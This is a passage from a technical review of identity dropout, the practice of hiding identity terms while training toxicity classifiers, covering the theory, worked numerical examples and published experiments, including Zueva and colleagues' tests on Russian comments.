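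*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) describes the same separation in a more general form. It expresses the best predictor for incomplete data as a collection of predictors, one for each pattern of missing inputs. With d inputs there can be $2^d$ of them, but a single flexible model trained on random patterns can approximate them all. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes this about REAL-X, a method for finding which inputs a prediction depends on. If the visible features are chosen independently of the input, the model approximates the probability of the label given those features.

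Some researchers hide inputs for this reason. The experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) needed label probabilities for any subset of the features, so the training program drew a new mask for each example and indicated to the network which features were masked. It also hid all the candidate features in an extra 5% of cases and showed all of them in 15%, so that the network was trained on enough of both extremes. Hiding features this way preserves predictions from complete inputs, which is an advantage here but a problem for debiasing, because debiasing should change the score for the complete text.

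The result also implies that identity dropout can help only by changing how a limited network generalizes from the comments it has. If nearly everyone who writes "I am a gay man" means no harm, an ideal learner gives the sentence a low score without dropout. Real classifiers have given such sentences high scores, which Dixon and colleagues traced to a shortage of them in the training data.

### Comments with several terms

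The result also holds for comments with several identity terms if each hidden term is replaced with a placeholder token that occurs nowhere else. The complete text still differs from every partly hidden version, so it keeps its own score. Deletion doesn't guarantee this, because a comment that loses one of its terms can turn into another comment that people write. For example, deleting only "Muslim" turns "a gay Muslim man" into "a gay man".

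Suppose that the data contain 1,000 copies of the shorter text, 60% of them toxic, and 200 copies of the longer one, 90% of them toxic. With a separate draw for each mention, the learner reads the shorter text in its original form with probability 1 − p, and as a remnant of the longer one with probability p(1 − p). The common factor cancels, and the best score is

$$\frac{1000\times 0.6+p\times 200\times 0.9}{1000+200\,p}$$

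The score of a visible term now depends on the dropout rate, rising from 0.60 without dropout to 0.627 at p = 0.5 and 0.646 at p = 0.9. Here that is the wrong direction, though the score would fall if the longer comments were less toxic. Making one random draw for the whole comment avoids this effect, because the program then deletes both terms or neither. A placeholder that also replaces rare words causes a similar mixture, because "a gay [unknown] man" can come from a comment with a hidden term or from one with an unusual word.

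### A corpus of 10,000 comments

An invented corpus shows how replacing an identity term with a placeholder differs from deleting it. The corpus has 9,000 comments without the term, of which 900 are toxic, and 1,000 comments that mention it once, of which 600 are toxic. The model's only input is whether the term is there. Its best score for each input is the toxic share of the comments that produce that input.

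| What the model sees | Ordinary training | Placeholder, p = 0.5 | Deletion, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 300/500 = 0.60 | 300/500 = 0.60 |
| The placeholder | – | 300/500 = 0.60 | – |
| Neither | 900/9,000 = 0.10 | 900/9,000 = 0.10 | 1,200/9,500 = 0.126 |

The placeholder gets the same score as the term because it replaces the term in a random half of the same comments. This is close to what Zueva and colleagues did, since their unknown-word token hardly ever replaces anything but an identity term. With deletion, the 500 comments that lost their term look the same as the 9,000 that never had one, and the score for comments without the term rises from 10% to 12.6%. As the dropout rate increases, that score approaches 15%, the toxic share of the whole corpus. The gap between comments with and without the term narrows from 0.50 to 0.47, but only because comments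 without the term score higher, and no harmless comment that mentions the group gets a lower score.

Josse and colleagues prove their main theorem for values that go missing regardless of what they are. Deletion breaks this condition, because only a term that is present can disappear. In *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021) prove a theorem that also covers this case. They show that filling a gap with a value that also occurs naturally gives a weighted average of two predictions. The weight α is the probability that the value was missing, given what the learner now sees. Deletion amounts to filling the gap with "no term", so here α = 500/9,500, or 0.053, and the formula gives 0.053 × 0.60 + 0.947 × 0.10 = 0.126, as in the table.

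A learner can make the best possible predictions only if it can always tell which values were missing, so Bertsimas and colleagues recommend coding a missing category as a new category. On 41 datasets, they compared this with filling in the most common category. Filling in the most common category lowered average accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06 with artificial labels, depending on the setup, but they found no significant difference with real labels, which were available for 35 of the datasets. The choice between placeholder and deletion may matter less in practice than in theory. They also judge methods by predictive accuracy, but in the invented corpus the most accurate score for the term is 0.60, which a developer wants to lower.

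Deleting words of every kind at random has a different effect. Wager, Fithian and colleagues (2014), in *Altitude Training*, assume that each document has a topic, that the topic sets the average count of every word, and that documents on all topics have the same average length. Under these assumptions, a given text has the same probability of belonging to a class whether it is a complete document or what remains of a longer one. The proof needs every word to have the same chance of deletion. If the program deletes only identity terms, the same calculation leaves an extra factor of

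$$e^{\,p\lambda_\tau}$$

on the probability of each topic τ, where $\lambda_\tau$ is the average number of identity terms in a document on that topic. The learner then treats every text as somewhat more likely to come from a topic where these terms are common. If those topics are also the more toxic ones, scores rise, as they did in the corpus.

Their argument also assumes that an excerpt deserves the same label as the whole document. This is plausible for a long film review but doubtful for abusive comments. Hiding "gay" in "That's so gay", for example, leaves a toxic label on two harmless words. Wager and colleagues add that dropout is unlikely to work well when a few words carry most of the information, which is common in short comments.

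### Where the signal goes in an additive model

Real classifiers can't give every text its own score. The simplest limited model is logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up:

$$\log\frac{f}{1-f}=b+w\cdot x+uT+vH$$

Here x records the context words, T is 1 if the identity term is visible, and H is 1 if the placeholder is there. Averaged over the random draws, the training loss with a dedicated placeholder is

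$$\sum_{\text{no term}}\ell(b+w\cdot x)+(1-p)\sum_{\text{term}}\ell(b+w\cdot x+u)+p\sum_{\text{term}}\ell(b+w\cdot x+v)$$

where the label in each loss is left out for brevity. For any choice of b and w, the last two sums are the same function, once of u and once of v. The same value minimizes both, so v = u. With that value in place, p drops out and what remains is the loss of ordinary training. The intercept, the context weights and the weight of the term all stay as they were, and the placeholder gets a copy of the term's weight. The network gets no incentive to rely more on the rest of the sentence.

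This result holds only with a single identity term and no penalty on large weights. If "gay" and "straight" share a placeholder, v has to be a compromise between two different weights. Context words that indicate which term was hidden then become useful for classifying the comment, so their weights can change.

Deletion removes the placeholder's weight, and the last sum becomes

$$p\sum_{\text{term}}\ell(b+w\cdot x)$$

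When a comment's identity term is hidden, the classifier has to predict toxicity from the intercept and the context words. The most useful context words are proxies, which appear more often in comments with the term. Suppose that a proxy such as "parade" appears in half of the corpus's 1,000 comments with the term and in 5% of the other 9,000. Suppose also that "parade" adds no information about toxicity once the term is known, so 60% of comments with the term and 10% of the others are toxic, whether or not they contain "parade". The table gives the best scores.

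| Comment contains | True toxic share | Placeholder, p = 0.5 | Deletion, p = 0.5, ideal learner | Deletion, p = 0.5, additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 10% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Only the proxy | 10% | 10% | 28% | 24% |
| Only the term | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |

Under ordinary training, the additive model gives the proxy a weight of 0 and the term a weight of 2.60. With deletion, the weights become 0.88 and 2.01. A comment about a parade that never mentions the group now scores 24% instead of 10%. Comments with the term but without the proxy improve, falling from 60% to 50%, so the invariance fails for this limited model. But part of the bias has moved to the proxy, and comments with both words score higher than before. Garg and colleagues warn that even with full removal, a model can still discriminate through other signals associated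 with the identity term. A test that only swaps identity terms would not reveal this shift, because the proxy stays in place during the swap.

### Dropout as a penalty on the weight

The well-known result that dropout shrinks weights doesn't contradict this, because it applies to a different operation. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) set a feature to zero with probability p and otherwise divide it by 1 − p, which keeps its average value the same as without dropout. At p = 0.5, for example, a feature that survives is doubled.

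For linear and logistic regression, they show that the average training loss then equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty that does not depend on the labels. If only the identity term has dropout, the penalty is approximately

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{\text{term}}s_i(1-s_i)\,u^2$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score for comment i. In a linear model with squared error, the factor $s_i(1-s_i)$ is absent and the formula is exact. The penalty is then the same as in ridge regression, a standard method that adds a cost for large weights.

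The invented corpus shows how much depends on the rescaling. Take a squared-error model, hold the intercept at 0.1 and let it learn only the identity weight u. Without dropout, u is 0.5, which gives the term its usual score of 0.60. A formula that van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) derive in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* gives the weight under any kind of random corruption. For this case it reduces to

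$$u=\frac{0.5\,m}{m^2+v}$$

where m and v are the mean and variance of the corrupted feature in comments that contain the term.

| Training at p = 0.5 | Values of the feature | m | v | Weight u | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Dropout with rescaling | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

With or without rescaling, the model predicts 0.60 during training whenever the term is visible. Rescaling doubles the feature's value in training, so the model needs only half the weight to reach that score (0.1 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.60). After training, the feature returns to its normal value of 1 and the score falls to 0.35. The improvement therefore comes from doubling the term's strength only during training. A logistic model with its intercept fixed at the log-odds of 0.1 behaves similarly, with its score falling from 0.60 to 0.29.

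The score of 0.35 is also the average of 0.60, the prediction with the term, and 0.10, the prediction without it. Van der Maaten and colleagues call a corruption unbiased if, as here, the prediction for a complete input equals the average prediction over its corrupted versions. They require this of any corruption that serves only to make a model generalize better, and they class plain deletion as biased.

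Replacing a word with a placeholder involves no rescaling, and Zueva and colleagues don't describe any. A developer could add rescaling by dividing the embedding of every visible identity term by 1 − p during training. In a network with several layers, the effect would no longer be a simple penalty on one weight, so the figures above would be at best a rough guide.

Even with rescaling, the penalty doesn't depend on the labels, so it applies to a term that indicates abuse just as it does to one that only seems to. It is also weak where the model is confident, because $s_i(1-s_i)$ is small for scores near 0 or 1. When every word has dropout, this favors rare words that help the model make confident predictions. Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. On test examples with an active useful feature,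 dropout classified 73% correctly and ridge regression 66%. *Dropout Regularization in Extended Generalized Linear Models based on Double Exponential Families* (2023) finds that dropout also penalizes rare features less in a wider family of models. An identity term that appears in 0.5% of comments and strongly predicts the label can be such a feature, so dropout on all words is a poor way to weaken it.

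### Hiding the words in use as well

Van der Maaten and colleagues distinguish two reasons for corrupting training data. Corruption can make a model generalize better to complete inputs, or prepare it for inputs that will be incomplete in use, such as readings from a network with broken sensors. For the second purpose, the training data should have the same gaps as the data the model will receive. Josse and colleagues advise replacing missing values the same way in training and in use. They treat a difference in the pattern of missing values between the two as a change in the data that calls for special methods.

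In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) generated examples with 20 features, one of which influenced the label much more than the others. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on complete examples, then deleted the strong feature from a growing share of the test examples. The classifier's error rate rose steadily. They also trained a classifier to withstand the worst possible deletion of one feature from each example, and its error rate stayed roughly constant.

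Like identity dropout, their method aims to stop a classifier from relying too much on a single feature, but it helps when that feature is missing from the test data. Identity dropout hides terms only during training, so the finished classifier scores complete comments. An ideal learner then uses only the predictor it built for complete texts.

Hiding identity terms when the classifier is in use changes its scores directly. Suppose that, of the 1,000 comments with an identity term, 800 contain "gay" (560 of them toxic) and 200 contain "straight" (40 of them toxic). As before, the model's only input is the term or its replacement.

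| Comment contains | Terms visible in use | Shared placeholder in use | Terms deleted in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| straight | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

When a shared placeholder replaces both terms, swapping one for the other doesn't change a comment's score. But most of the gain in equality comes from giving comments that mention "straight" higher abuse scores. Comments with either term still score far above comments with neither, because the placeholder still marks them. Deleting the terms in both training and use removes this difference too, but the classifier can then no longer use them to help detect real abuse.

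The dropout rate in training should match the rate in use. If a program deletes the terms half the time in training but always in use, the model gives every comment a score of 0.126, although 15% of them are toxic. Deleting the terms every time in training (p = 1) gives the correct 0.15. If the program replaces the terms with a placeholder instead, the model learns a score of 0.60 for comments containing it at any dropout rate above zero, so a mismatch does less harm.

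A developer could also score each comment twice, once with the terms visible and once with the placeholder, and average the results. This would give 0.65 for "gay" and 0.40 for "straight", halving the difference between them. Weighting the two scores unequally would reduce the difference by more or less than half, and the developer could change the weights without retraining the classifier.

These figures apply to a model whose only input is the identity terms. In a real comment, the other words may still identify the group. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". After the program hides the first word of each, a classifier can still use "church" and "temple" to tell the sentences apart and score them differently.

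## Why it can still help a neural network, and where pre-training interferes

An ideal learner gives "I am a gay man" the same score with or without identity dropout, but a real network is trained on a limited number of comments, and developers often stop after a few passes over them. What the network has learned by then depends partly on which signals it learned first, and identity dropout can change that order.

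### Easy signals come first

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that predicts the label and may then ignore others that predict it equally well, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates it on data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. Randomizing the simplest feature in the test data reduced the AUC to about 0.5, the level of chance, while randomizing all the complex features left it at 1.00, so the networks had not used the complex features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the bias and proves that networks with one hidden layer have it.

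In a toxicity classifier, an identity term is easy to learn because it is a single token, while the evidence in the context is spread over many words and their order. Once the network has learned the identity term, it learns less from the context, an effect that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation. With log loss, each comment changes the weights of its words in proportion to the label minus the score. If "gay" alone already pushes a toxic comment's score close to 1, little error remains, so an insult in the same comment gains hardly any weight.

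A network's reliance on one feature can be hard to undo. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the researchers moved the points slightly, so that the horizontal position alone was enough, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and ordinary dropout made no difference.

Hiding the identity term removes the easy signal from some of the training texts. In the previous section's invented corpus, 60% of the comments with the term were toxic, compared with 10% of the others. An additive classifier that has learned these averages but nothing yet about the context shows how much hiding the term could matter. For this classifier, the table gives the label minus the score, which determines how much one comment changes the weights of its context words.

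| What stands in the term's place | Score | Toxic comment | Harmless comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term itself | 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| A placeholder for this term only | 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| A placeholder for many terms, 20% toxic on average | 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 |

Deleting identity terms more than doubles the pressure on the network to learn the insults in toxic comments. Replacing a single term with a placeholder helps only until the network learns how often comments containing the placeholder are toxic, because it can then use the placeholder as easily as the term to predict toxicity. A placeholder shared by many terms works almost as well as deletion if, for most of those terms, the comments containing them are rarely toxic.

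Word dropout is limited because, as the last column shows, the classifier learns less from a harmless comment when its identity term is hidden, since the comment's score is already low. Copies with hidden terms therefore mainly train the classifier to recognize abuse without the group's name. The copies with visible terms have to correct the false alarm on "I am a gay man". This becomes easier once the classifier can identify most toxic comments by their insults and no longer needs a high weight on "gay".

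### How long an easy signal delays learning

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) measures this delay in a toy task. Each example has one of 50 numbered contexts, and the label depends only on whether that number is even or odd. Each example also has a two-valued feature that usually matches the label, much as an identity term does in skewed data. A single-layer linear model can solve the task perfectly by learning a weight for each context. The table shows the average number of training steps this took over 25 runs, both for this task and for versions with more contexts.

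| How often the easy feature matches the label | 50 contexts | 100 contexts | 500 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3,680 | 5,466 | 11,127 |
| 90% | 2,664 | 3,789 | 7,912 |
| 75% | 1,420 | 1,952 | 4,321 |
| 50% (no information) | 306 | 330 | 576 |

With 50 contexts, training took twelve times as long with a feature that was nearly always right as with a useless one. During the delay, the models tended to get stuck at the accuracy that the nearly reliable feature gives by itself. A developer who stopped training early would have a model with 96% accuracy whose errors all fell where the feature was misleading. The delay was smaller in deeper models. Two-layer models took 691 steps with the nearly reliable feature and 141 with the useless one, while three-layer models took 302 and 106.

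Identity dropout would make the easy feature useless in a fraction p of the examples, so the model should learn the contexts sooner. But Chiang did not test this. The toy task is also easier than classifying real comments, because its context always determines the label.

### Masking identity terms in pre-training

Chiang did test one remedy, masked language modeling, which is pre-training in which a network guesses hidden words from the surrounding words. In the toy task, the first layer of a two-layer model learned to predict the easy feature from the context before the model saw any labels. With 96% agreement and 500 contexts, this pre-training cut the number of steps from 1,953 to 857. With 50 contexts the gain was small, from 691 to 614.

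The paper gives a mathematical reason. Write $X_1$ for the identity term, $X_2$ for the context, Y for the label and $\Pi=P(X_1\mid X_2)$ for the network's guess at the term, assumed to be perfect. Π contains everything that the context reveals about the term, so once Π is known, the term and the context are independent. If the context determines the label, the term then adds nothing about the label either:

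$$H(Y\mid\Pi)=H(Y\mid\Pi,X_1)\le H(Y\mid X_1)$$

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. The guess is therefore at least as informative as the term itself and just as simple, so a network that tends to learn simple signals can now learn one from the context.

Chiang then tried this on hate speech. To make the bias strong, Chiang trained the networks on only those hateful texts that mentioned an identity with a non-offensive word such as "woman" or "gay", and on a random sample of harmless texts. The networks kept BERT's word embeddings, but all other layers started from random weights and were pre-trained only on this small collection. The false positive rates below come from 602 test texts that mention an identity this way. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, comes from all 12,893 test texts.

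| Identity terms in pre-training | False positive rate | F1, all texts |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 46.3% | 80.3 |
| Never masked | 32.5% | 79.8 |
| Masked as often as other words, with some random words spared | 25.7% | 78.9 |
| Masked as often as other words (15%) | 25.1% | 78.5 |
| Always replaced with the unknown-word token | 21.7% | 77.8 |

The third row is a control in which as many words are spared from masking as in the second row, but they are chosen at random. The difference between 32.5% and 25.7% therefore comes from masking the identity terms, not from masking more words.

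The lowest false positive rate came from a network that never saw an identity term in pre-training, and so never had to guess one. The theory attributes the reduction in bias to guessing these terms, so it does not fully explain this result. Chiang suggests that the terms contain little useful information for this task. The F1 score fell each time the false positive rate improved, so the less biased networks were slightly worse overall. But the network with the lowest false positive rate had the highest accuracy on texts with identity mentions, at 77.3%.

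This is only indirect evidence for identity dropout. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the hidden word, whereas identity dropout hides the word during training on the labels, when the network learns only to predict whether the text is toxic.

### Abuse that depends on a combination of words

"Belong in the kitchen" is harmless when the sentence is about plates and abusive when it is about women, and the word "women" isn't abusive either. To recognize the abuse, a classifier has to learn an interaction, an effect that the words have only in combination. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, show that dropout slows this kind of learning. If a program drops each input with probability p, a combination of k inputs stays complete with probability

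$$(1-p)^k$$

and the training signal for the interaction shrinks by the same factor. At p = 0.5, a single input keeps half of its signal, a pair a quarter and a group of three an eighth.

They tested this by adding an extra class to a collection of newsgroup texts. A text belonged to this class if k artificial features all had high values. The best dropout rate was 0.375 when k was 1, 0.25 when k was 2 and 0.125 when k was 3. On bicycle rental data, which contain real interactions between the hour, the day and the week, the best rate was 0.

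Identity dropout has a milder effect because it can remove only listed words. "Women belong in the kitchen" stays complete with probability 1 − p, regardless of how many context words the interaction involves. The network therefore trains on the full sentence half as often as in ordinary training at p = 0.5, and a tenth as often at p = 0.9. The rest of the time, it has to predict the toxic label from "belong in the kitchen" and whatever replaces "women", which could teach it to flag the sentence about plates.

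Identity dropout also interferes with learning harmless combinations, because the network can learn that "gay" is innocent after "I am a" only when it reads both. With a distinct placeholder for dropped terms, this slows learning but doesn't change the best final score, so longer training could make up for it. But Lengerich and colleagues found that networks learn simple effects first even without dropout, and that stopping early adds to dropout's effect on interactions. A developer who adds identity dropout without training for more epochs may therefore end up with a classifier that has learned fewer of these combinations.

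### Why cleaning the training data can fail

A pre-trained network has already been trained on a huge amount of other text containing identity terms, whereas most of the reasoning so far assumes that a network first encounters them in the toxicity data. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained network, by continuing its training on the toxicity-labelled Wikipedia comments of Dixon and colleagues. They then repeated the fine-tuning after removing all mentions of 50 identity terms from the comments.

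In a network without pre-training, the terms' biases before and after the removal were almost uncorrelated (0.09). In the pre-trained network the correlation was 0.93, so the terms that had caused the most false alarms still did. It rated a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic. Giving up pre-training would avoid this but lower accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%.

This is surprising, because the same study traces most of the bias to the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in an identity's toxic mentions was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate. A large increase in the negative sentiment that the pre-trained network linked to the identity was associated with a rate only 3.7% higher. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learned how "gay" is used from insults on the web, and applies what it learned even if the fine-tuning data never contain the word.

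Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) offer a related explanation based on proxies in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*. During pre-training, a network sometimes has to guess "gay" from the words around it, and sometimes those words from "gay". This links the term to its usual neighbors, which can still activate the same association after the term is removed. A network with random weights has no such links. The link is the same guess Π that Chiang considers useful. Whether it helps depends on the neighbors, because an insult that predicts "gay" is good evidence of abuse but "sexuality" is not.

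To find the proxies, Panda and colleagues used normalized pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word w occurs with an identity term a than it would by chance:

$$\text{nPMI}(w,a)=\frac{1}{-\log P(w,a)}\,\log\frac{P(w,a)}{P(w)\,P(a)}$$

The value is 0 for words that occur independently and 1 for words that always occur together. The identity terms and every word whose value was above a threshold were masked, and BERT was then fine-tuned on the masked text. The table gives the false positive rate, in percent, averaged over identities, for template sentences and real comments. The spread is the standard deviation between identities.

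| Masked in fine-tuning | Templates | Spread, templates | Real comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3 | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Identity terms | 7.7 | 24.2 | 3.4 |
| 30% of all words, chosen at random | 7.7 | 23.8 | 4.9 |
| Identity terms and proxies | 1.8 | 6.5 | 1.7 |

Masking only the identity terms made no clear difference, and neither did random masking of all words on the templates. Masking both the identity terms and the proxies reduced the rate by three quarters on the templates and by half on real comments. A randomized version, which masked each word with a probability that rose with its nPMI, did much less than consistent masking and reached only 5.4% on the templates. BERT's mask token worked better than a token for unknown words.

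The proxies for "gay" included "lesbian" and "sexuality", but also "sucks", "die" and several slurs. Masking the hostile words removes real evidence of abuse. On real comments that mention an identity, average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.8% even though false positives became rarer, which suggests that the classifier missed more abuse. The experiment supports the idea that neighboring words matter, but it can't separate the effect of masking neutral proxies from that of masking insults.

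It also differs from full removal. Every identity appears in the same template sentences, so the classifier must have seen the terms during testing to treat identities so differently. The setup therefore combines p = 1 in training with visible terms in use, and fine-tuning cannot correct what the network learned about "gay" in pre-training. Identity dropout with p below 1 makes that correction possible, but the comments where the terms stay visible still have the skewed labels. Steed and colleagues found that a few remaining mentions were enough to bring the bias back in a network without pre-training. Neither team tested random hiding of identity terms alone.

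Cleaning can work in some tasks. When Panda and colleagues trained BERT to recognize people's occupations from online biographies, masking the pronouns reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men from 0.145 to 0.103. Masking a random 30% of all words instead reduced it to 0.110.

Recent studies show that the underlying problem persists, though they test other remedies or none. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used language models to find suspicious word patterns and edit them out of texts without changing the meaning. The resulting changes in predictions showed that BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns, and RoBERTa on six, when judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also applied their method to toxicity, retraining a classifier's last layer on groups of comments balanced by such patterns, but accuracy was still only 70.1% for the worst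 combination of identity and label.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four large language models that classify hate speech from a prompt. All four scored above 95% balanced accuracy on a standard test, but changing only the identity term reversed the classification of 0.9% of hateful templates for the best model and 10.5% for the worst. Identity dropout would require fine-tuning these models on labeled comments, so developers who only write a prompt can't use it.

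### Raising ordinary dropout instead

Some researchers have tried to weaken unwanted associations with ordinary dropout, which needs no word list. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) continued BERT's pre-training with dropout raised from 0.10 to 0.15 for attention and from 0.10 to 0.20 for hidden units. They expected this to disrupt the attention that strengthens associations between words. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) and *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (Matzken, Eger and Habernal, 2023) reported less encouraging results.

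| Study | Model and measure | Neutral value | Usual dropout | Higher dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues | BERT, linking "she" to occupations | 0 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Webster and colleagues | BERT, gender gap in real biographies | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Meade and colleagues | BERT, gender associations | 0 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Meade and colleagues | BERT, racial associations | 0 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
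| Meade and colleagues | BERT, religious associations | 0 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Matzken and colleagues | GPT-2, men preferred in occupations | 50% | 59.1% | 66.6% |

The large improvement in the first row was the best result from a search over several dropout rates, and the F1 score on the underlying task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, fell from 0.93 to 0.88. The increase in the last row is also uncertain, because further training alone had moved the score twice as far as raising the dropout rate did. The original GPT-2 scored 43.7%, and the 59.1% is its score after Matzken and colleagues trained it further on books with the usual dropout.

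The studies may disagree partly because of how they measured bias. The three rows from Meade and colleagues come from a test that compares the network's internal representations of sentences. Meade and colleagues consider this test unreliable because it finds no significant gender bias in GPT-2. None of the three studies measured false alarms in toxicity detection. An improvement in the internal representations might also not survive fine-tuning. When Steed and colleagues added random noise to RoBERTa's embeddings, the model's associations changed drastically, but the largest biases of the finished toxicity classifier, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

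## What experiments on identity dropout found

Only one published experiment appears to have tested identity dropout itself, hiding identity terms at random during training and leaving them all visible afterwards. Zueva and colleagues at the Russian social network VK reported it in 2020. Dropout alone raised their bias score by 0.01 on one collection of comments and did not raise it on two others, which is unsurprising if the classifier can still score a visible term as it would have without dropout. Dropout usually had a larger effect when they combined it with extra training data. Other researchers have tested related methods, such as masking group names throughout training or averaging several models that each ignore some words.

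### A test on Russian comments

Zueva and colleagues collected 100,000 comments from a major Russian social network. They trained on 80,000 and kept 10,000 each for validation and testing. They also used two other collections as benchmarks, one from Andrusyak and colleagues with 2,000 comments in a mixture of Russian and Ukrainian, and one from Smetanin with about 14,000 in Russian.

Their main network uses attention to combine the embeddings of a comment's tokens. Unlike BERT, it was not pre-trained as a whole, but its embeddings were pre-trained on Russian subtitles, so the identity terms already carried some associations when training began. The paper describes no part of the network that records word order, so the network may have treated a comment as little more than a set of words.

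Training ran for up to 100,000 steps of 128 comments each, or about 160 passes through the data, and ended early if validation results stopped improving. With p = 0.5 and that many passes, practically every comment containing a single listed word would appear both with the word and with the unknown-word token in its place.

The team combined dropout with two other methods. The first used a language model to generate 25,000 extra training comments, each starting from a random word on the team's list and continuing for up to 20 words. The team assumed these comments would be harmless because the model was trained on news, fairy tales, classic literature and similar texts. The second method trained the network to also predict which class of listed word a comment contained, such as sexism or nationalism. This task had the same weight as toxicity in the training loss.

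The table gives GMB-AUC first and F1 second, each averaged over three training runs. Higher is better for both.

| Other methods | Dropout | Own comments | Andrusyak | Smetanin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.60 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.80 |
| None | Yes | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.82 |
| Second task | No | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.82 |
| Second task | Yes | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.83 |
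| Generated comments | No | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.83 |
| Generated comments | Yes | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.86 |
| Both | No | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.84 |
| Both | Yes | 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.86 |

On the team's own comments, dropout alone raised GMB-AUC slightly, from 0.60 to 0.61, but lowered F1 more, from 0.71 to 0.65. When the training data included the generated comments, dropout raised GMB-AUC from 0.65 to 0.67 and F1 from 0.74 to 0.76. With the same training data, it also improved both scores on the Smetanin benchmark, but on the Andrusyak benchmark it lowered GMB-AUC from 0.58 to 0.55 and raised F1 slightly.

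The loose word list may explain the drop in F1, because hiding a word in a threat can remove the reason for the toxic label. The generated comments may have made dropout more useful. Each of them starts with a listed word, so in each pass about 12,500 of them start with the placeholder instead. If these comments are harmless, the placeholder becomes a weaker sign of abuse, and the network has to learn more from the other words. Zueva and colleagues did not test either explanation.

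They attribute the weak results on the Andrusyak benchmark to its many Ukrainian abusive words. A Russian word list would miss many Ukrainian terms, which could explain why dropout brought no gain. But it doesn't explain a loss of 0.03, especially as the generated comments had raised the score there from 0.54 to 0.58.

### Separating dropout from the other two methods

The network that combined all three methods had the highest GMB-AUC on the team's own comments, 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the basic network. Very little of this gain depended on dropout. Removing either dropout or the second task lowered the score only to 0.67, while removing the generated comments lowered it to 0.61.

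The study covers all eight combinations of the three methods, so each method's average effect is easy to calculate. For dropout, it is the average difference between the four settings with dropout and the four matching settings without it. The table gives the change in GMB-AUC, then in F1.

| Method | Own comments | Andrusyak | Smetanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity dropout | +0.01 / −0.02 | −0.02 / 0.00 | +0.02 / +0.02 |
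| Generated comments | +0.06 / +0.07 | +0.03 / +0.02 | +0.04 / +0.03 |
| Second task | +0.01 / +0.02 | +0.01 / 0.00 | +0.02 / +0.01 |

The generated comments had the largest effect on GMB-AUC in all three collections. Some of that effect may come from having more training data. Dixon and colleagues checked for this by adding random passages to a control model's training data, but Zueva and colleagues did not train a comparable control on generated comments without listed words.

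With dropout, F1 on the team's own comments fell by 0.06 and 0.08 in the settings without generated comments and rose by 0.02 and 0.04 in the settings with them. The average change obscures this difference. A developer who wants to use dropout on similar data therefore has good reason to add harmless examples as well.

### How far the Russian results can be trusted

Three runs per setting are few for differences this small. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% margin of error for dropout's effect on GMB-AUC is between ±0.004 and ±0.018, depending on the setting. These margins are rough because three runs are too few to estimate the variation well. The published scores are also rounded to two decimals, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.61 could be almost nothing or almost 0.02. The gain of 0.02 from adding dropout to the generated comments and the loss of 0.03 on the Andrusyak benchmark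 are both probably more than chance variation between runs.

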